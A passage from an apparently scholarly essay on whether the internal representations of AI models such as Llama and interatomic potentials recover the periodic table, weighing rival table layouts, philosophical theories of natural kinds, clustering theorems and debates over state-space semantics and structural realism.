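The choice of layout also depends on which compounds chemists have made. Leal, Llanos and colleagues (2022), in *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s*, asked when the known compounds first contained enough information for a periodic system. They measured how often one element could replace another across 11,356 substances that chemists had reported by 1868, just before Mendeleev's first table.

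To compare bromine with chlorine, they replaced each element's symbol with X in the formulas of its compounds and looked for bromine formulas that matched chlorine ones. Sodium bromide and sodium chloride both become NaX, for example. By 1869, 344 of bromine's 659 formulas had a match, so bromine's similarity to chlorine was 344/659, or 0.52. Chlorine's similarity to bromine was only 349/1,556, or 0.22, because chemists had made far more chlorine compounds. For each year from 1800 to 1868, the researchers linked every element to its most similar element and put the elements in order of atomic weight.

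At first, too few compounds were known to identify each element's closest partner. Boron had nine equally similar partners and silicon had 11. In 1826 the similarities suddenly became more stable, and boron and silicon each had a single closest partner. More than 40% of the links found in 1826 lasted until the end of the period studied, as did most of those present around 1840. The most persistent groupings include the alkali metals, the halogens, oxygen's family, and the trio of iron, cobalt and nickel. Leal and colleagues say the compounds already encoded the system about 25 years before anyone formulated it.

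The researchers mostly used modern formulas, which chemists of the time did not have. In 1840 many chemists disagreed about atomic weights and therefore about the formula for water. Leal and colleagues repeated the analysis with historical weights and still found the main features in the 1840s.

The similarities were faint. More than 80% of them were below 0.1, meaning an element typically shared less than a tenth of its formulas with the element most similar to it. Chemists could notice them because they were widespread, but which similarities they could see depended on which compounds chemists liked to make. By 1868, a random 5% of the known compounds was enough to reveal that sulfur resembles oxygen. Finding that molybdenum resembles tungsten took 30%, because organic chemists, who made most of the new compounds after 1830, rarely used either metal.

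Some of the links also favour a particular layout. After 1826 silicon's closest partner was titanium, and thorium's became tin once chemists knew that thorium could combine in the same proportions as tin. The eight-column table puts silicon and titanium together in group IV, while the 18-column chart puts them ten columns apart, in groups 14 and 4. Germanium, which is directly below silicon in the modern chart, was still unknown then, so it could not be silicon's closest partner. But silicon still resembles titanium, and someone who studies minerals has good reason to prefer the table for earth scientists that Vernon mentions, in which one column consists of carbon, silicon, titanium, zirconium and hafnium.

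A follow-up, *The six stages of the convergence of the periodic system*, extends the analysis to 2021 and finds that the system has been stable in its present form since around 1980. The researchers expect it to change little, partly because chemists keep making the same kinds of compounds. The system's stability therefore partly reflects chemists' habits, which may also have affected what the Atom2Vec model learned from counts of compounds.

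### Turning the circle by 40 degrees

Nearly all these layouts order the elements by atomic number, which replaced atomic weight in the 1910s, and show similar properties recurring at intervals. All of them group lithium, sodium and potassium in one family, and chlorine, bromine and iodine in another. They differ in where rows end, how many columns there are, whether chlorine and manganese share a column because of their similarities, and where hydrogen, helium and the members of group 3 go. A model whose vectors for the halogens form a cluster has matched a grouping that all the layouts share.

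The Llama spiral was supposed to match something more specific, the 18 columns of the chart. Its angle grows by 20° for each column. Suppose that a researcher uses the left-step table instead. Group 3 is now the first of the 18 columns, group 18 is the sixteenth, and groups 1 and 2 are the last two. Every column number has dropped by 2, counting around the circle, so every angle has dropped by 40°. These are the angles for seven elements:

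| Element | 18-column chart | Left-step table | Left-step table, turned by 40° | Eight-column table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0° | 0° | 40° | 0° |
| Beryllium | 40° | 0° | 40° | 90° |
| Neon | 0° | 320° | 0° | 0° |
| Sodium | 20° | 340° | 20° | 45° |
| Chlorine | 340° | 300° | 340° | 315° |
| Manganese | 140° | 100° | 140° | 315° |
| Copper | 220° | 180° | 220° | 45° |

After a turn of 40°, the left-step angles are the same as those of the wall chart for every element except helium. The experiment cannot detect such a turn. The new coordinates are just weighted sums of the old ones:

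cos(θ − 40°) = 0.77 cos θ + 0.64 sin θ

sin(θ − 40°) = 0.77 sin θ − 0.64 cos θ

Tables made by cutting the circle open at different places look quite different on paper, but a spiral has no cut. If the spiral were turned, Lei and Cooper's fitted map would adjust, just as it would if the spiral were stretched, and the patched vector would be exactly the same.

Helium's own answer is worth 2 percentage points out of 100, and helium slightly affects the fit for the other elements. That second effect nearly vanishes on the widening spiral, where an element's distance from the axis equals its atomic number. Helium would move 40°, or about 1.4 units, on a figure up to 100 units across. Moving hydrogen from group 1 to the halogens is also a 40° shift, from 20° to 340°, and hydrogen is even closer to the axis. Both effects are well within the scores' margin of error, so neither dispute could show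 up in them. The group 3 dispute doesn't arise, because the 50 elements stop at tin, seven places before lanthanum.

So the success of the two best spirals supports the left-step table just as well as the wall chart.

### Comparisons that would separate the layouts

The eight-column table would be a real rival. Each of its groups takes up 45°, so manganese lies in the same direction from the axis as chlorine, and copper in the same direction as sodium. In the 18-column version these pairs are 200° apart, and no rotation or stretching can bring them together. The eight-column spiral is also smoother at the start, where boron comes 45° after beryllium instead of 220°. The noble gases fit in easily, because some short tables put them in group 0 and others in group VIII, and these are the same direction on a circle of eight.

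The short form might do well, since the groupings in DPA-2, one of the models trained on energies, resembled it more than the wall chart. But a good score would be harder to interpret for Llama, because many older books label chlorine's column VIIA and manganese's VIIB, and a language model could have learned the eightfold pattern from those labels.

Row numbers offer a way to test the left-step table. The version of the experiment that combined the angle with the row took its rows from the usual table. In the left-step table, 40 of the 50 elements have a row number one higher, and the ten in the s columns keep theirs. Neon, for instance, moves from row 2 to row 3, but sodium stays in row 3. A linear map can't convert one set of rows into the other, so a researcher could run the experiment with each set and compare the results.

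The 32-column table has the same groups as the wall chart but gives a different spiral. If each column takes up 360°/32, or 11.25°, groups 1 and 2 lie close together near the start of the circle, and groups 4 to 18 are squeezed into its second half. Scandium and yttrium are in column 17, at about 191°, if lutetium is placed below them, and in column 3, at about 34°, if lanthanum is. In this layout, then, the dispute over group 3 does affect two of the first 50 elements. If the 18-column spiral clearly beat this one, the result would concern the width of the chart rather than anything chemists argue about.

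Any of these comparisons should use the same prompt for every layout, and a layer that the researchers did not choose with one of the layouts in mind. With only 50 elements, comparing the layouts element by element is also better than comparing two percentages. If two layouts give different results for ten elements and agree on the rest, one would have to win at least nine of the ten to make chance an unlikely explanation. Two equally good layouts would split at least that unevenly about 2% of the time.

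To test whether lanthanum or lutetium belongs in group 3, the researchers would need to include heavier elements and account for the model's training text. Vernon cites a survey of 193 chemistry books in which 130 had lanthanum in group 3, 30 had lutetium, and 33 had neither. A language model that placed lanthanum there might only reflect the majority view in its training text. A model trained on energies would avoid that problem, but if some properties support lanthanum and others lutetium, its answer would probably depend on which properties matter most for predicting energies.

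Helium is an even harder case because there are two correct ways to group it. If a model's vector for helium is close to its vector for neon, that fits how chemists describe helium's behavior, which Scerri does not dispute. If a probe for the number of outer electrons groups helium with beryllium, that is also correct, because both have two.

The result also depends on the question the model has to answer. Lei and Cooper asked for the atomic number, on which all the layouts agree. If they had asked for the highest oxidation state, which is 7 for both chlorine and manganese, the eight-column spiral might have won. If they had asked whether the element is a metal, the spiral would probably have done badly.

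## Whether the scheme marks natural kinds

Chemists can correctly group helium with neon or with beryllium, depending on what they want to know. If every classification of the elements depended on chemists' purposes, a match between a classification and a model's vectors would show only that the model had learned those purposes. But if some groupings reflect the structure of the world, other capable learners should find them too, even without reading any chemistry. Philosophers disagree about which groupings reflect that structure, and so about how much of our taxonomy such a learner would share.

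In *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) distinguishes kinds, which belong to the world, from categories, which belong to our language and theories. Atoms of uranium-238 form a kind, but atoms of elements whose English names begin with "b" do not, even though that category is clear. Nobody can compare a category with a kind directly, so the evidence that a category matches a kind is that it helps people predict, explain and build things.

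### The element, the group and the system

Gold, the halogens and the periodic system as a whole are candidates for natural kinds. Gold is the strongest candidate. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and atoms have only whole numbers of protons, so there are no borderline cases.

The halogens are less sharply defined. In *The Periodic Table and the Philosophy of Classification*, Hjørland and Scerri (2011) debate how natural the table is. Hjørland quotes Scerri's admission that the test for belonging to a group is "by no means as clear-cut" as the test that tells elements apart, though Scerri still thinks the groups are objective. The periodic system is a different sort of candidate for a natural kind, because it is a pattern across all the elements rather than a class of them.

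Studies of models provide almost no evidence about the first candidate, the elements. An interatomic potential takes each atom's atomic number as input, Atom2Vec took chemical symbols, and Llama takes the elements' names. These inputs already distinguish the elements, so the models' vectors can be evidence only about groups and the periodic system. To test the elements themselves, a researcher would have to give a model measurements of unlabelled samples and see whether it sorted them by atomic number.

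The scheme might not mark natural kinds. Scerri and Pizzochero recount in *Structural Realism in Chemistry* that researchers in the 1910s found what looked like many new elements, each with its own atomic weight. They turned out to be isotopes, atoms with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Keeping them apart would still help a learner predict radioactive decay.

### Would a different learner agree with us?

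Essentialists hold that a kind has an underlying nature that makes its members what they are. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived this view in the 1970s, drawing many of their examples from chemistry. On their account, gold is the element with atomic number 79, and it was that element before anyone knew about protons. Fool's gold was never gold, even when people believed it was.

This gives a reason to expect agreement from a learner that investigates matter deeply enough, but not from one that sees only colour and hardness, since people used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses the name "microstructuralism" for the view that microstructure alone settles what chemical kinds there are, and notes that philosophers dispute how well chemistry supports it. The philosopher John Dupré, whom Hjørland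 quotes, raises one difficulty. A neutral iron atom and the ferric ion in rust both have 26 protons but behave very differently. A learner that classified only by reactions might put them in separate classes.

W. V. Quine argued in a 1969 essay that a learner needs some standard of similarity to generalise at all. Without one, the behaviour of sodium would give the learner no more reason to expect something of potassium than of wood. Quine thought that natural selection gave people a standard that worked well enough for survival. Colour is prominent in that standard, though it matters little in fundamental physics. The sciences gradually replace the inborn standard with better ones.

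If Quine is right, two learners should tend to group things the same way where they have had to predict similar things. Training also pushes a neural network to predict well, which fits the earlier results, in which models trained on energies grouped the halogens together but protein models recovered the evolutionary tree poorly. A language model has to predict words, so its groupings should match chemistry only to the extent that writing about chemistry does.

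Khalidi objects that similarity explains little, because everything is similar to everything else in some respect. Even the elements whose names begin with "b" have that in common. A more useful account is that members of a kind share a cluster of properties. To explain why they do, Richard Boyd proposed the *homeostatic property cluster*, in which some mechanism makes the properties tend to occur together and no single property is essential. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies the idea to medicine, where the underlying disease process explains why certain symptoms, biological signs, responses to treatment and outcomes usually occur together.

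For the halogens, the mechanism would be an outer shell that is one electron short of full. This makes the elements reactive, gives them a charge of −1 in salts and leads their atoms to bond in pairs. A learner that knew nothing about electrons could still notice that these properties occur together. Boyd's theory therefore gives a reason to expect the learner to group the elements as we do, if its data cover several of the properties.

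Boyd's account also suggests that a model should be unsure about the same cases as chemists. Hydrogen would be a good test, because chemists dispute which column it belongs in. A model that put hydrogen between the halogens and the alkali metals would support Boyd better than one that put it clearly in group 1, where the standard periodic table has it.

Dupré calls his view promiscuous realism. He accepts that things have objective properties but thinks there are many legitimate ways to classify things by them. In *Promiscuous Realism* (Dupré 1996), he allows that biologists might one day agree on a single concept of species, but thinks the evidence is against it. In a note on the debate between Hjørland and Scerri, he gives the example of olivine, which makes up much of the Earth's upper mantle. Olivine is a variable mixture of two minerals, one containing magnesium and the other iron. A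 chemist can describe its composition, but geologists have the category because of olivine's role in the structure of the Earth.

On this view, a learner should share our taxonomy where it shares our interests. In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, Brigandt adds that philosophers should study every kind together with the aims that lead people to refer to it, including ethical and environmental aims. So if a chemist's taxonomy matches one found in an interatomic potential, that may show only that predicting energies is close to what chemists do.

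Khalidi thinks that when a category serves an interest, some authors conclude too quickly that it is not real. If the interest is in describing the world accurately, a category can serve it by being accurate. A learner with that interest should then find many of the kinds that our sciences have found. Training a model on chemists' writing optimizes for something slightly different, an accurate account of what chemists write.

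In most of these theories, agreement between learners is evidence that a grouping is natural. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, makes agreement part of the definition by taking natural kinds to be the categories that best serve both us and a wide range of agents with other aims and abilities. Li and Walsh's seven interatomic potentials are a narrow range by this standard, because all predict energies and forces. The evidence would be stronger if a model that predicts toxicity and another that predicts spectra also needed the halogens as a category.

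### Seven hundred tables and one law

Birger Hjørland, an information scientist, believes that people should and do classify things to suit their purposes. He admits that the periodic table is a hard case for this view because it looks so much like a discovery. His main evidence is that chemists have published more than 700 versions, which he thinks reflect their designers' interests. He quotes the chemist Henry Bent, who compared asking for the best periodic table to asking for the best table of data in a chemistry handbook.

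Scerri replies that the tables are all attempts to express one periodic law. Chemists may disagree about the tables because they want them for different uses, but this doesn't make the law a convention. Hjørland points out that food chemists and agricultural chemists care about different properties of the elements. Scerri thinks this only shows how general the periodic system is. It describes the broadest relations among the elements, so it may not yield the predictions a particular trade needs.

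Dupré and Scerri also disagree about whether chemistry's goals shaped the periodic table. Dupré suggested that the table suits chemists so well because they want to analyse matter into its structural parts. Scerri answers that Mendeleev disliked atomic theories and never accepted the electron, so he can't have built the table to serve a theory of structure. This is a good reply to Dupré's particular suggestion, but it doesn't show that Mendeleev had no purpose. He wanted to know how elements combine, and someone who wanted to know which ones are poisonous would have begun differently.

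The number of tables is weak evidence for Hjørland's view, since most of them differ only in how they look. His better argument is that the periodic law is vague. Scerri states it as an approximate repetition in the elements' properties "after certain regular but varying intervals", and Hjørland asks which properties count. A law loose enough to fit every table can't settle whether helium belongs above neon or whether the table should have eight columns or 18, so a model could learn the law without learning any particular table.

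Hjørland suggests comparing the classes people get when they classify things by observed properties, by a clear theoretical principle, by history and by usefulness. If all four methods gave the same classes, he would be willing to call those classes natural kinds "in a sense of that term". Three of the methods group the halogens together, because they behave alike, their outer electrons match, and chemists find the group useful. Classifying them by history would split the group, because stars made most bromine and iodine by adding neutrons to lighter nuclei and made most chlorine in other ways.

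### Many laws, or one structure

Seifert, in *The many laws in the periodic table*, rejects the assumption that there is a single periodic law. Chemists use the standard table's 118 elements, 18 groups, 7 periods and 8 families to state many separate regularities, such as "halogens are highly reactive" and "gold is unreactive". She argues that each is as good a candidate for a law of nature as the usual examples in philosophy. These regularities support predictions and claims about what would happen in other circumstances, though most hold only within certain ranges of temperature, pressure and purity.

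This makes the disagreement over tables less puzzling. Seifert sets the alternative tables aside, but her argument easily extends to them. The eight-column table shows that chlorine and manganese both reach an oxidation state of +7, while the 18-column table shows how differently they behave otherwise. Both facts hold, but a table that makes one easy to see may hide the other.

It also means that a model may have learned only part of the periodic table. It might have learned the regularity about halogens but not the one about how atomic size changes along a row, so researchers should test each regularity separately. Seifert leaves open whether groups are as real as elements, partly because some of the heaviest elements do not behave as expected from their groups.

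Scerri and Pizzochero defend the system as a whole with *structural realism*, the view that successful science describes the relations between things more reliably than the things themselves. The philosopher John Worrall's standard example is light. Fresnel described it as waves in an invisible medium called the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but some of Fresnel's equations remained in Maxwell's theory.

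The periodic system, they argue, has survived in the same way. Mendeleev had no explanation for it. J. J. Thomson then explained it by rings of electrons, Niels Bohr by orbits, and later physicists by quantum mechanics, with relativity added for the heaviest elements. The system also made predictions possible. To estimate the atomic weight of a missing element, Mendeleev averaged the weights of potassium, calcium, titanium and vanadium:

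(39 + 40 + 48 + 51) / 4 = 44.5

He predicted 44, and the element, now called scandium, has an atomic weight of 44.96.

If the relations are what is real, a learner could share the periodic system with us yet have a completely different idea of what an element is. Thomson and Mendeleev both accepted the periodic system, though Mendeleev doubted that atoms existed. This theory gives more weight than any of the others to a match in geometry, because a geometry consists of relations.

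But Scerri and Pizzochero exaggerate when they write that the structure has "remained intact". They define the system by relations among atomic weights, and chemists have since replaced atomic weight with atomic number. Chemists also had to add a column for the noble gases and lengthen the rows for the rare earths. Only a set of families and the periodic repetition lasted, and the rival layouts have little more than these in common.

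Scerri and Pizzochero's treatment of the heaviest elements raises another problem. Experiments suggested that rutherfordium behaves more like plutonium than like the other members of its group. They count this as a challenge that the table withstood, because relativity explains the anomaly. That is reasonable if an element's place depends on the overall pattern. But a model that learned only from how elements behave might put rutherfordium near plutonium, and we would be wrong to count this as a failure to understand the element.

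They also argue that there is one best table, the left-step version, because it is the most regular. A learner would arrive at the same table only if it also gave more weight to regularity than to the similarity between helium and neon.

### Whether clustering can find kinds

A *clustering algorithm* groups unlabelled items by similarity. The philosopher David Watson argued in 2023 that people learn to identify natural kinds through such algorithms "or something very much like them". He did not claim that natural kinds are whatever an ideal algorithm would find, since some kinds might be impossible to compute. Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, describes the argument that followed.

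Tom Sterkenburg objected that the choice of how to measure distance, made before the algorithm starts, largely determines the result. In the first section's example of six elements with invented vectors, changing one weight from 1 to 1/8 changed the clusters from columns to rows, and nothing in the algorithm favoured either result. Sterkenburg also objected that clustering has no clear standard of success, citing a 2002 theorem by Jon Kleinberg.

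The theorem concerns any rule that takes two or more items, with the distances between them, and divides the items into groups. Kleinberg set out three conditions that seem reasonable:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible way of dividing the items, there are some distances for which the rule gives that division.
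- *Consistency*: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups leaves the groups unchanged.

No rule can satisfy all three. If one did, then by richness there would be distances A for which it gives every item its own group, and distances B for which it puts all the items in a single group. We can scale A down until each distance is less than its counterpart in B. By scale invariance, every item still has its own group. We can then stretch each distance until it equals its counterpart in B. Every distance is between items in different groups, so consistency requires that every item keep its own group. But the distances are now B, for which the rule puts all the items in a single group, which is a contradiction.

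With the weights that produce rows, for example, lithium is 0.5 from fluorine and 1 from sodium, and the largest distance between any two of the six elements is 2.5. Three ordinary rules all sort the elements into the three rows, but each breaks a different condition.

| Rule | A case that causes trouble | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Join elements less than 0.75 apart | Multiply all distances by ten, and every element is alone | Scale invariance |
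| Join the closest elements until three groups remain | The rule can never return two columns | Richness |
| Join elements closer than 30% of the largest distance | Move potassium and bromine away until the largest distance is 10, and the other two rows merge | Consistency |

In the last case the rule hasn't obviously made a mistake, since it is sensible to treat the other four elements as one group once potassium and bromine are far away. Consistency is therefore a more demanding condition than it first appears. Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman later showed that similar conditions are compatible if they apply to a score for the quality of a clustering instead of to the rule that produces the clustering.

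Kleinberg's theorem shows that no rule has all three properties for every possible set of distances, so researchers have to decide which one to give up. The halogens could still be a kind, and an algorithm could still find them. The theorem supports Sterkenburg's claim that people make choices the data do not settle, but it gives no reason to think all the choices are equally good. It is also about a single division into groups. The rows and columns of the periodic table cut across each other, so no single division could show both.

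Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, answered that the distance measure is part of the algorithm. Without all the choices people make in setting one up, little of the algorithm would be left. He also said he had meant only that clustering is "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds". HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from a Stuttgart computing centre, gives the claim as "some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds", and adds the joking hope that its author's own algorithms are among them. The joke is fair, because the weaker claim doesn't help a researcher recognise which algorithms can do this.

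Watson proposes testing whether clusters are *stable*, meaning that they reappear when a researcher reruns the algorithm on part of the data, and whether they *generalise* to new data. Testing for stability helps guard against noise, but it doesn't show whether to group the six elements by row or by column. If a researcher leaves out any one element, the other five still fall into the same rows. With equal weights and a cut-off of 3 units, they also still fall into the same columns.

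Generalisation is a better test if the new data include new properties. Suppose a researcher learns that sodium is a soft metal. Grouping elements by their column in the periodic table correctly predicts that potassium is one too, while grouping them by row wrongly predicts that chlorine is. But if the researcher learns that sodium has three electron shells, grouping by row gives the right answer for chlorine, and grouping by column gives the wrong one for potassium, which has four. Which grouping does better depends on the property that somebody wants to predict, as Dupré would expect.

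Resampling also tests only part of what philosophers mean by stability. Kendig and Grey, in *Can the Epistemic Value of Natural Kinds Be Explained Independently of Their Metaphysics?*, discuss a theory on which a kind's properties would stay together even if circumstances differed in relevant ways. They argue that nobody can judge this without some view of what holds the properties together. If chemists' habits helped produce a cluster in a database of compounds, the cluster could reappear in every random half, because the same chemists supplied both halves.

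Mollema criticises both Sterkenburg and Watson. He thinks Sterkenburg asks too much, because an algorithm with no mathematical guarantee can still help scientists approximate natural kinds. That is right, but it does not answer Sterkenburg's point about the distance measure. Mollema argues against Watson that everyday categories rarely match scientific ones. For example, people use the word "water" for many liquids that contain a lot besides H₂O. So something like clustering may explain how people arrive at kinds, but not at *natural* kinds. Language models learn from both everyday and scientific writing, so a cluster in their vectors could come from either.

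### When a classifier can tell two groups apart

Unlike a clustering algorithm, a probe uses categories that the researcher supplies in advance. Neuroscientists studying male and female brains have argued for years about whether success at sorting things into supplied categories is evidence that those categories are natural kinds.

In 2015, Daphna Joel and colleagues set two conditions for distinct male and female brain types, as Mind Hacks' *No male and female brain types* (2017) explains. Particular brain features must differ between the sexes with little overlap, and each brain must have consistently male or consistently female features. Machine learning seemed to offer another way to find such types. According to *Because the machine can discriminate*, it gave a "truly categorical" method to researchers who already thought of the sexes as categorically distinct, and this led to a flurry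 of publications.

The classifiers do much better than chance. In *Not so binary or generalizable*, Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025) criticise a widely publicised study of this type, noting that its classifier misclassified 18% of participants when tested on new data. They say this error rate matches the average of the past 12 years and is not evidence of a categorical difference.

A classifier can be fairly accurate even when there are no separate types. Suppose researchers take 100 independent measurements of each brain, and the male and female averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each one. A classifier using one measurement identifies a person's sex correctly 54% of the time. A classifier using all 100 is correct 84% of the time, because the small differences add up. Yet if each measurement follows a bell curve within each sex, there is no gap between the groups,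 and a graph of equal numbers of men and women has a single hump even on the combined score that separates them best.

Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, thinks that both sides of the dispute make implausible assumptions about what a kind requires. Joel's conditions do look too strict as a general test. For example, carbon is a nonmetal and lead is a metal, but they are in the same column of the periodic table. Ward relies on cluster theories instead, and concludes from the evidence that male and female brains are not natural kinds. She warns against confusing supervised classification, where researchers supply the labels, with scientific classification. Some methods that work without labels might help find kinds if researchers use them cautiously.

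The same warning applies to probes for chemical groups. If a probe succeeds on elements left out of its training, this shows only that the vectors carry information about the label, which could be true even if the label were just a useful convention. A cluster that appears without labels is better evidence of a natural kind, though Sterkenburg's points about distance still apply.

### How much agreement each view supports

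The theories differ less about the halogens than about the exact columns of the table. These are the expectations they support for a learner that has never read our texts:

| View | Should it find families such as the halogens? | Should it find one exact set of columns? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | Yes, if a family has a nature of its own, such as its outer electrons | Perhaps, but outer electrons alone put helium with beryllium |
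| Quine | Yes, if it has to predict how elements combine | Only if the finer divisions improve its predictions |
| Boyd | Yes, with blurred edges | No, because borderline elements may have no single right place |
| Dupré | Yes, if it shares chemists' interests | No |
| Khalidi | Yes, if the families help it to explain and predict | Only the columns that do the same |
| Structural realism | Yes | Yes, and Scerri and Pizzochero would expect the left-step table |
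| Franklin-Hall | Yes, if the families would serve many other kinds of learner | Only if the exact columns would too |

All of these views therefore allow for a model trained on energies to group the halogens together, and its agreement with us is some evidence that the family is more than a convention among chemists. Agreement on all 18 columns of the periodic table would be more surprising, and most of these philosophers would see it as a reason to check whether the table had got into the training data.

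The taxonomy was certainly in Llama's training data. A language model could learn the halogens from descriptions of how they react, but it could learn the seven days of the week equally well, and no theory of natural kinds predicts that an unrelated learner would have the concept of a week.

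## Whether the same structure means the same concept

A model's vectors might match a real family, such as the halogens, even though the model doesn't share our concept of a halogen. Philosophers were already debating this possibility in the 1990s, when the networks researchers could use to study it had only a few units.

### Positions without axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in the space of its activations, and that concepts close together have similar meanings. His critics Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore called this *state-space semantics*. It offers a simple explanation of why people largely agree about which things are alike, and why they recognise a word faster after a related one.

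In 1992 Fodor and Lepore objected that a position means nothing without its axes. In the first section's example of six elements, chlorine is at (2, 5). Another network may also have something at (2, 5), but if its axes measure different properties, that thing needn't resemble chlorine. We would have to know that the two networks' axes mean the same thing before we could compare positions, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

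Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that comparing the axes is unnecessary. They measured the distance between every pair of points in each network and correlated the two lists of distances, much as representational similarity analysis does. This method works even if the networks have different axes or different numbers of axes.

Laakso and Cottrell tested this by training small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of the light from each sample, written in one of three ways. Others received only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, which was useful because the list had all the reds first, then all the yellows, and so on. They thought of the four kinds of input as the sense organs of four species.

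Networks of the same species had similar distances, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between the three species that measured light were above 0.8, though two of those species had almost identical inputs. Agreement with the species that received list numbers was somewhat lower. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 units in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.93 if they had the same kind of input. But the correlation between networks that measured light and networks that received list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they had trained the networks for less time.

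The method shows that researchers can compare two networks without interpreting their axes, which Fodor and Lepore had doubted. But Laakso and Cottrell also claim that points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same distances to other points, and their own experiment makes this hard to believe. If somebody reshuffled the list, the networks that measure light would still sort the samples correctly, while the networks that receive list numbers would label green samples red. However similar their distances were before, one kind of network was responding to light and the other to places in a list. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn that representational similarity analysis can mislead researchers about the mechanisms inside the systems they compare.

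### Lively rocks

Fodor and Lepore (1999) reply in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that Churchland confuses two kinds of space. Each axis of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each axis of a semantic space is a property, such as hardness. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces, so Churchland needed a further argument to show that states with matching neural distances also match in meaning. Fodor and Lepore say he never gave one.

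They also offer a counterexample in which one person thinks about rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another person agrees about all three but also thinks that rocks are alive, and livelier than turtles. The two people's concepts of a rock have the same position on the three shared axes, yet it seems wrong to call the concepts similar.

This is a good objection to comparing only the axes that two people share. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell, whose distances include every axis. A rock would be farther from a feather or a brick for the second person than for the first. But if the second person thought all minerals were equally lively, a comparison of minerals alone would miss the difference, and the researcher would have to add something else, such as a turtle. Lei and Cooper's study of Llama is limited in the same way. Its items are all chemical elements, so it could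 not detect a misunderstanding that affected every element equally.

Fodor and Lepore object more generally to replacing sameness of meaning with similarity. Someone in a deathbed coma is in a state similar to death but isn't dead. Our concept of bromine may well be the chemical concept most similar to our concept of chlorine, though the two concepts are different. So a high similarity score between a model's vector and a human concept does not show that they are the same concept.

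Fodor and Lepore's best argument starts from Churchland's later view that an axis for redness has its meaning because red things cause activity along it. They ask why the concept of a dog can't get its meaning from dogs in the same way. If it can, the concept's position among other concepts no longer determines its meaning.

### Newman's objection

A related argument is much older. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell defended an early form of structural realism, on which we know only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. His argument works for any structure, including a small one:

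1. Suppose all we know is that some relation divides the things in the world into two families of three.
2. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs. The relation "is in the same family as" is the set of all pairs of things that belong to the same family.
3. Take any six things, such as a spoon, a stamp, a river, a shoe, a moon and a song, and number them from 1 to 6.
4. Define a relation R that holds between any two of the things numbered 1 to 3, between any two of those numbered 4 to 6, and in no other case.
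5. R has exactly the structure that we claimed to know about, and there is such a relation wherever there are six things.

So we learn only how many things there are from the claim in step 1. The same argument applies to the 1,225 distances between 50 elements, because we can take any 50 objects and assign them "distances" equal to the ones in Llama. The claim that the model's geometry mirrors some relation among the elements is therefore empty unless we specify the relation.

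Giving some of the words fixed meanings helps only a little. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) applies Newman's reasoning to a scientific theory whose words for observable things already have meanings, while its other words mean only "some relation or other". Such a theory is true as long as it gets the observations right and there are enough unobservable things. For a language model, the text would correspond to the observations, and the claim that its vectors also capture some structure or other behind the text would add almost nothing.

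Philosophers usually avoid this problem by restricting which relations count. Others have tried to leave the relations unrestricted and add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this approach needs the restriction anyway.

Good studies of models already make such a restriction. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, compared language models with scans of people's brains as they read a Harry Potter story. They used some of the words to fit a map from brain activity to the model's vectors, then tested it on the rest. In up to about a quarter of the test cases, the right word was among the ten nearest out of 1,291. Chance would give less than 1%, and an older set of word vectors gave about 6%. Li and colleagues point out that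 they compared two particular relations, closeness in the model and closeness in the scans, rather than just asserting that some relation matched. Those two relations could easily have failed to match.

This answers the objection that the result is trivial. But the researchers fitted the map using about 950 examples for which they already knew which word went with which scan. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* explains the remaining problem. On one reading of Russell, we know only how many things there are. On another, we know a particular structure, which is far from trivial, but we still don't know which objects have it.

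### Six vectors without labels

Suppose a researcher has the six vectors from the first section without their labels, and knows only how far apart the elements should be. There are 720 ways to put six labels on six points, and the distances rule out 716 of them. The other four are the correct labelling and three that flip the pattern left to right, top to bottom, or both. The label "lithium" could therefore go on the point for lithium, potassium, fluorine or bromine.

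Most of this ambiguity arises because the example is so regular. If fluorine were at (1, 6) instead of (1, 5), only the correct labelling would fit. Real vectors are much less regular, so the distances among a few dozen items may well fit only one labelling.

Even a unique labelling doesn't show what kind of thing the points stand for. The point for chlorine could stand for chlorine or for the word "chlorine". The names of similar elements occur in similar sentences, so the names have much the same pattern of similarities as the elements. Changing every label from an element to its name doesn't change any of the distances in the model.

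In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) thinks that a matching structure is never enough for representation, because such matches are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog still wouldn't represent the asteroids, because the match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

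For Williams, the match has to help explain the system's success, and training determines what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people will write. The first stage of training rewards only prediction, so it supports the view that the model's vectors represent words. Many models then go through a second stage that rewards answers people prefer, and people care about what an answer means, so Williams concludes that language models might represent things in the world. The second stage has limits too, because people who hadn't heard about the move would also reward "Warsaw".

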